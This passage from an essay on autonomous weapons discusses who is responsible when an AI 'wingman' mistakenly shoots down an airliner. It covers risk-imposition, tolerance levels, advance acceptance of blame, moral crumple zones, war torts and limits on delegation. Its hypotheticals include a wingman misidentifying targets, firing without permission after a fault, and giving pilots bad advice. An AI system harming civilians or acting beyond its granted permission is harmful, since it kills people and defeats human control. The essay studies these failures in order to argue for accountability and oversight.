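Sharing responsibility does not settle who should be punished or how severely, and it can hide a danger that no single person created. Suppose a programmer, a tester, a planner, a commander and a pilot each make a choice that adds a 1 per cent chance of a mistaken attack. Each choice may look reasonable by itself, but the combined chance of nearly 5 per cent may not be. After the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the fleet commander admitted that he had failed to assess such accumulated risks. Unless someone is assigned to add up the risks, each person can blame the others for the total.

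### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, replies that commanders control more than Sparrow and Matthias allow. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that:

- if the commander gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

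Suppose a pilot gives a wingman a ten-minute permission for a block of sky, and it shoots down an airliner there. The pilot controlled whether aircraft in the block were at risk from the wingman, but not whether this airliner was hit, since the wingman might have identified it correctly from a slightly different radar angle. Himmelreich holds the pilot responsible for imposing that risk. In the earlier example, about one permission in six led to a mistaken attack, so the pilot would have to justify taking that chance.

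Many people would say that the pilot is responsible for the loss of this particular airliner. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true:

1. The pilot did not control whether this airliner was hit.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The pilot is responsible for the loss of this airliner.

He rejects the third. Other philosophers reject the first by using a weaker definition of control, or the second because they think people can be responsible for bad luck or for the later effects of an earlier choice. He argues that the supposed gap can be avoided in several ways, all of which leave the pilot responsible for something.

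In one of his examples, a killer uses a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer does not control which captive dies, but this is no excuse. Commanders usually have better intentions than killers, so another of his examples is a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader is answerable for the decision, which means explaining it and perhaps apologising, but may not deserve any blame.

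On Himmelreich's view, two pilots who give identical permissions for equally good reasons are equally responsible, even if only one pilot's wingman encounters an airliner. An air force that accepted this would investigate reckless permissions even when they caused no harm, whereas in practice investigations usually begin after someone has died.

His definition also separates two kinds of failure. If the wingman misidentifies an aircraft inside the permitted block, the risk came from the pilot's order. If a fault makes the wingman fire without permission, the attack did not depend on the order, so the second half of the definition is not met.

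The reply applies only when the commander could have chosen not to use the weapon. A pilot whose superiors insisted on area permissions did not make that choice, so the superiors bear more of the responsibility. Himmelreich also assumes that commanders' areas of control do not overlap. If the pilot, an E-7 operator and a command centre could all permit the same attack, each might claim that the attack would have happened without them. This is another reason for a wingman to take orders from only one controller at a time.

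Himmelreich leaves open when a commander is blameworthy as well as answerable, how unlikely an outcome can be and still count as part of the risk, and what difference a large organisation makes. A pilot also needs accurate figures to accept a risk knowingly. If the air force has advertised a 2 per cent error rate and a faulty update has raised it to 20 per cent, the pilot has knowingly accepted only the smaller risk.

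### How many mistakes are tolerable

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may be nobody's fault, and argue that this need not make a weapon wrong. They give the example of a bridge with a five-tonne limit. If it collapses because someone drives a seven-tonne lorry over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builders put too much sand in the concrete, they are responsible, and the inspector probably is too. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the extra money for a stronger bridge would have been better spent elsewhere.

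They call the required degree of reliability a tolerance level. For autonomous weapons, governments would have to set and enforce the level, engineers to meet it, and commanders to use the weapons only in approved conditions. Anyone who failed in one of these duties without an excuse could be blamed for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone fulfilled their duties, a civilian might still die without anyone being to blame.

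Sparrow might object that this lets a country protect its own pilots by endangering foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with policies for a population of 20 million, the first three of which they take from the philosopher James Lenman:

| Policy | Risk of death per person | Expected deaths | Does anyone face more risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | – |
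| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | No |
| Help most people at others' expense | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 | Yes, 1 million people |
| Help everyone, but some more than others | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 | No |

The third policy causes fewer deaths than the second but is unfair to the million people whose risk it increases. The fourth is unequal but leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can resemble the fourth policy, because the country's own pilots would face no risk and foreign civilians would face less than they would from an all-human force. Simpson and Müller also require the risk to civilians to be as low as the technology allows.

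That test is harder to pass than it looks. Suppose crewed fighters fly 10,000 sorties in a campaign and make one mistaken attack in every 5,000, or two in all. Wingmen make half as many mistakes per sortie, but they are cheap, so the air force flies 40,000 sorties with them instead. They make four mistaken attacks, so civilians are in more danger even though each sortie is safer. Averages can also mislead. If wingmen are safer over open sea but more dangerous near the coast, passengers on coastal routes are like the unlucky million in the table.

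A single attack also cannot show whether a weapon meets such a standard. Simpson and Müller compare such a weapon to a malaria drug that occasionally causes hallucinations. Regulators need results from many patients to judge whether the drug is acceptably safe. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a wingman hits the wrong target in fewer than one attack in 100, testers would need about 300 realistic attacks in a row without a mistake. Before a war, nearly all of them would have to be simulated. The fairness argument is persuasive if the numbers are right, but an air force has an interest in optimistic ones, so someone independent should check them.

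### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This answers Sparrow's objection that blaming an officer for a machine they did not control would be unfair, because the person has agreed to be held responsible.

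People can take on only some burdens by agreement. A parent can promise to pay for windows a child breaks, and a minister can resign over a department's mistake. But a court would not imprison an innocent volunteer in place of a murderer, because agreeing to be punished does not make someone guilty. The proposal therefore works best for duties such as explaining the attack, apologising and resigning. It cannot justify a manslaughter conviction if the person who signed took proper care.

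The promise also has to be voluntary. A minister or general can usually refuse to field a weapon, though doing so might end their career. A young pilot who must sign a form before flying with wingmen has little choice, and probably cannot change the software or the rules of engagement either. It would be better for a senior official to sign a promise limited to a particular software version, area and type of target. If the official knew the promise would be enforced, they would have good reason to read the test results before signing.

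### The pilot as a crumple zone

Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly be blamed, but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish observed that people often blame whoever was nearest. A car's crumple zone is designed to collapse in a crash and protect the people inside. In what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

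Blame can fall this way even when the operator did something wrong. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal accident investigators criticised both her inattention and Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

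It was fair to blame Vasquez for not watching the road, but her fault did not excuse the company, because blaming one person doesn't reduce the blame another deserves. The same would be true if a pilot carelessly approved an attack after bad advice from a wingman. If an inquiry stopped after proving the pilot careless, the wingman would give the next pilot the same bad advice.

Suppose two pilots approve an attack on the same airliner. The first is under no threat, has thirty seconds to decide and can see that the target is climbing along an airline route. This pilot could check with an E-7 crew by radio but doesn't. The second is dodging a missile when four requests arrive together, and has five seconds to stop each attack. The mission commander chose that setting, and the pilot had no authority to change it. It is fair to blame the first pilot, even if the software was also defective, but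 blaming the second mainly protects the commander and the people who designed the display.

Aviation safety specialists use a "substitution test" that can help separate such cases. They ask whether other people with similar training would have acted the same way in the same situation. Investigators could put ten qualified pilots in a simulator, replay the recorded displays and see how many approve the attack. If nine do, punishing the original pilot is unlikely to prevent another mistake. Investigators should then examine the training and design, though the attack may still have been unreasonable, since all ten pilots may have learned the same bad habit. The simulation should include the rest of the pilot's workload, because a pilot in a six-g turn may miss an airliner that would be obvious at a desk.

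Manuals and regulations can set the pilot up to take the blame before anything goes wrong. Matthias argues that a manual transfers control to the operator by describing what the machine will do. If the manual includes a warning that the radar is unreliable near coasts, but the pilot has no other way to identify a target from the cockpit, the pilot receives the responsibility without the control. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders are responsible "for everything their command does or fails to do". Applied consistently, a rule like this also covers the mission commander, whose command includes the pilot. An air force that applied it only to the pilot would be using it to protect senior officers.

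Commanders can shift blame onto software as well as onto pilots. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing ethical danger is commanders using AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. Filler attributes much of the pressure to do so to competition with technologically capable rivals, which makes hesitation look dangerous. A commander who gives wingmen broad permissions on the grounds that the enemy's machines will act first has still made a choice. The urgency may justify that choice, but the commander should have to show that a narrower permission would not have worked.

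### What the remedies can fix

The families of the airliner's passengers need compensation whether or not anyone is guilty. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society often spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. In 2016 Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a similar approach for war, which she called "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay. Under her proposal, a state would be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by its autonomous weapons, without proof that any individual committed a crime. In 2022 she proposed a broader system in which states would pay for harm to civilians from both lawful and unlawful acts of war.

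The difference matters when an enemy decoy has deceived a careful pilot. The attack may have been lawful, so the families might get nothing under the 2016 proposal but could claim under the later one. Under either proposal, they would not have to identify a culprit among the pilot, commander and programmer, and the state would bear more of the cost of its mistakes. But a rich state might pay and carry on. The $61.8 million settlement for the Iranian victims of Flight 655 is about the estimated price of three wingmen. States would also have to agree to such a system, and some of the most powerful have resisted binding rules on these weapons.

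Voluntary payments are easier to arrange but much less dependable. In 2019, Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments for civilian harm, made without admitting legal liability. If the Pentagon divided a full year's funds among the families of 160 passengers, they would receive less than $19,000 per victim. The government could negotiate a larger settlement, as it did with Iran, but the families could not force it to.

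Compensation does not explain why the attack happened or stop the pilot from being blamed. A named official should therefore approve each combination of software version, mission and limits, and should have to explain the decision publicly after a mistaken attack. Directive 3000.09 already requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons, but their approval can be years old by the time a wingman fires. The new official would need the power to refuse approval, access to all the test results and responsibility for combining risks that others had assessed separately. Without these, the official, like the pilot, would be blamed for attacks they had little power to prevent.

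Limits on delegation address the loss of control directly. Miller would prohibit weapons that no human can override once activated, but allow some supervised weapons under strict conditions. An air force could apply the same idea to wingmen by making permission to attack expire when the link fails, giving pilots enough time to judge each request, and banning learning in flight. These limits would make wingmen less useful in battle, especially against an enemy who jams links. They would prevent the attack in the failed-link version of the airliner case and make careless approvals less likely in other versions, but a decoy could still fool a careful pilot. The families would then still need compensation and an explanation, but the pilot would not deserve punishment.
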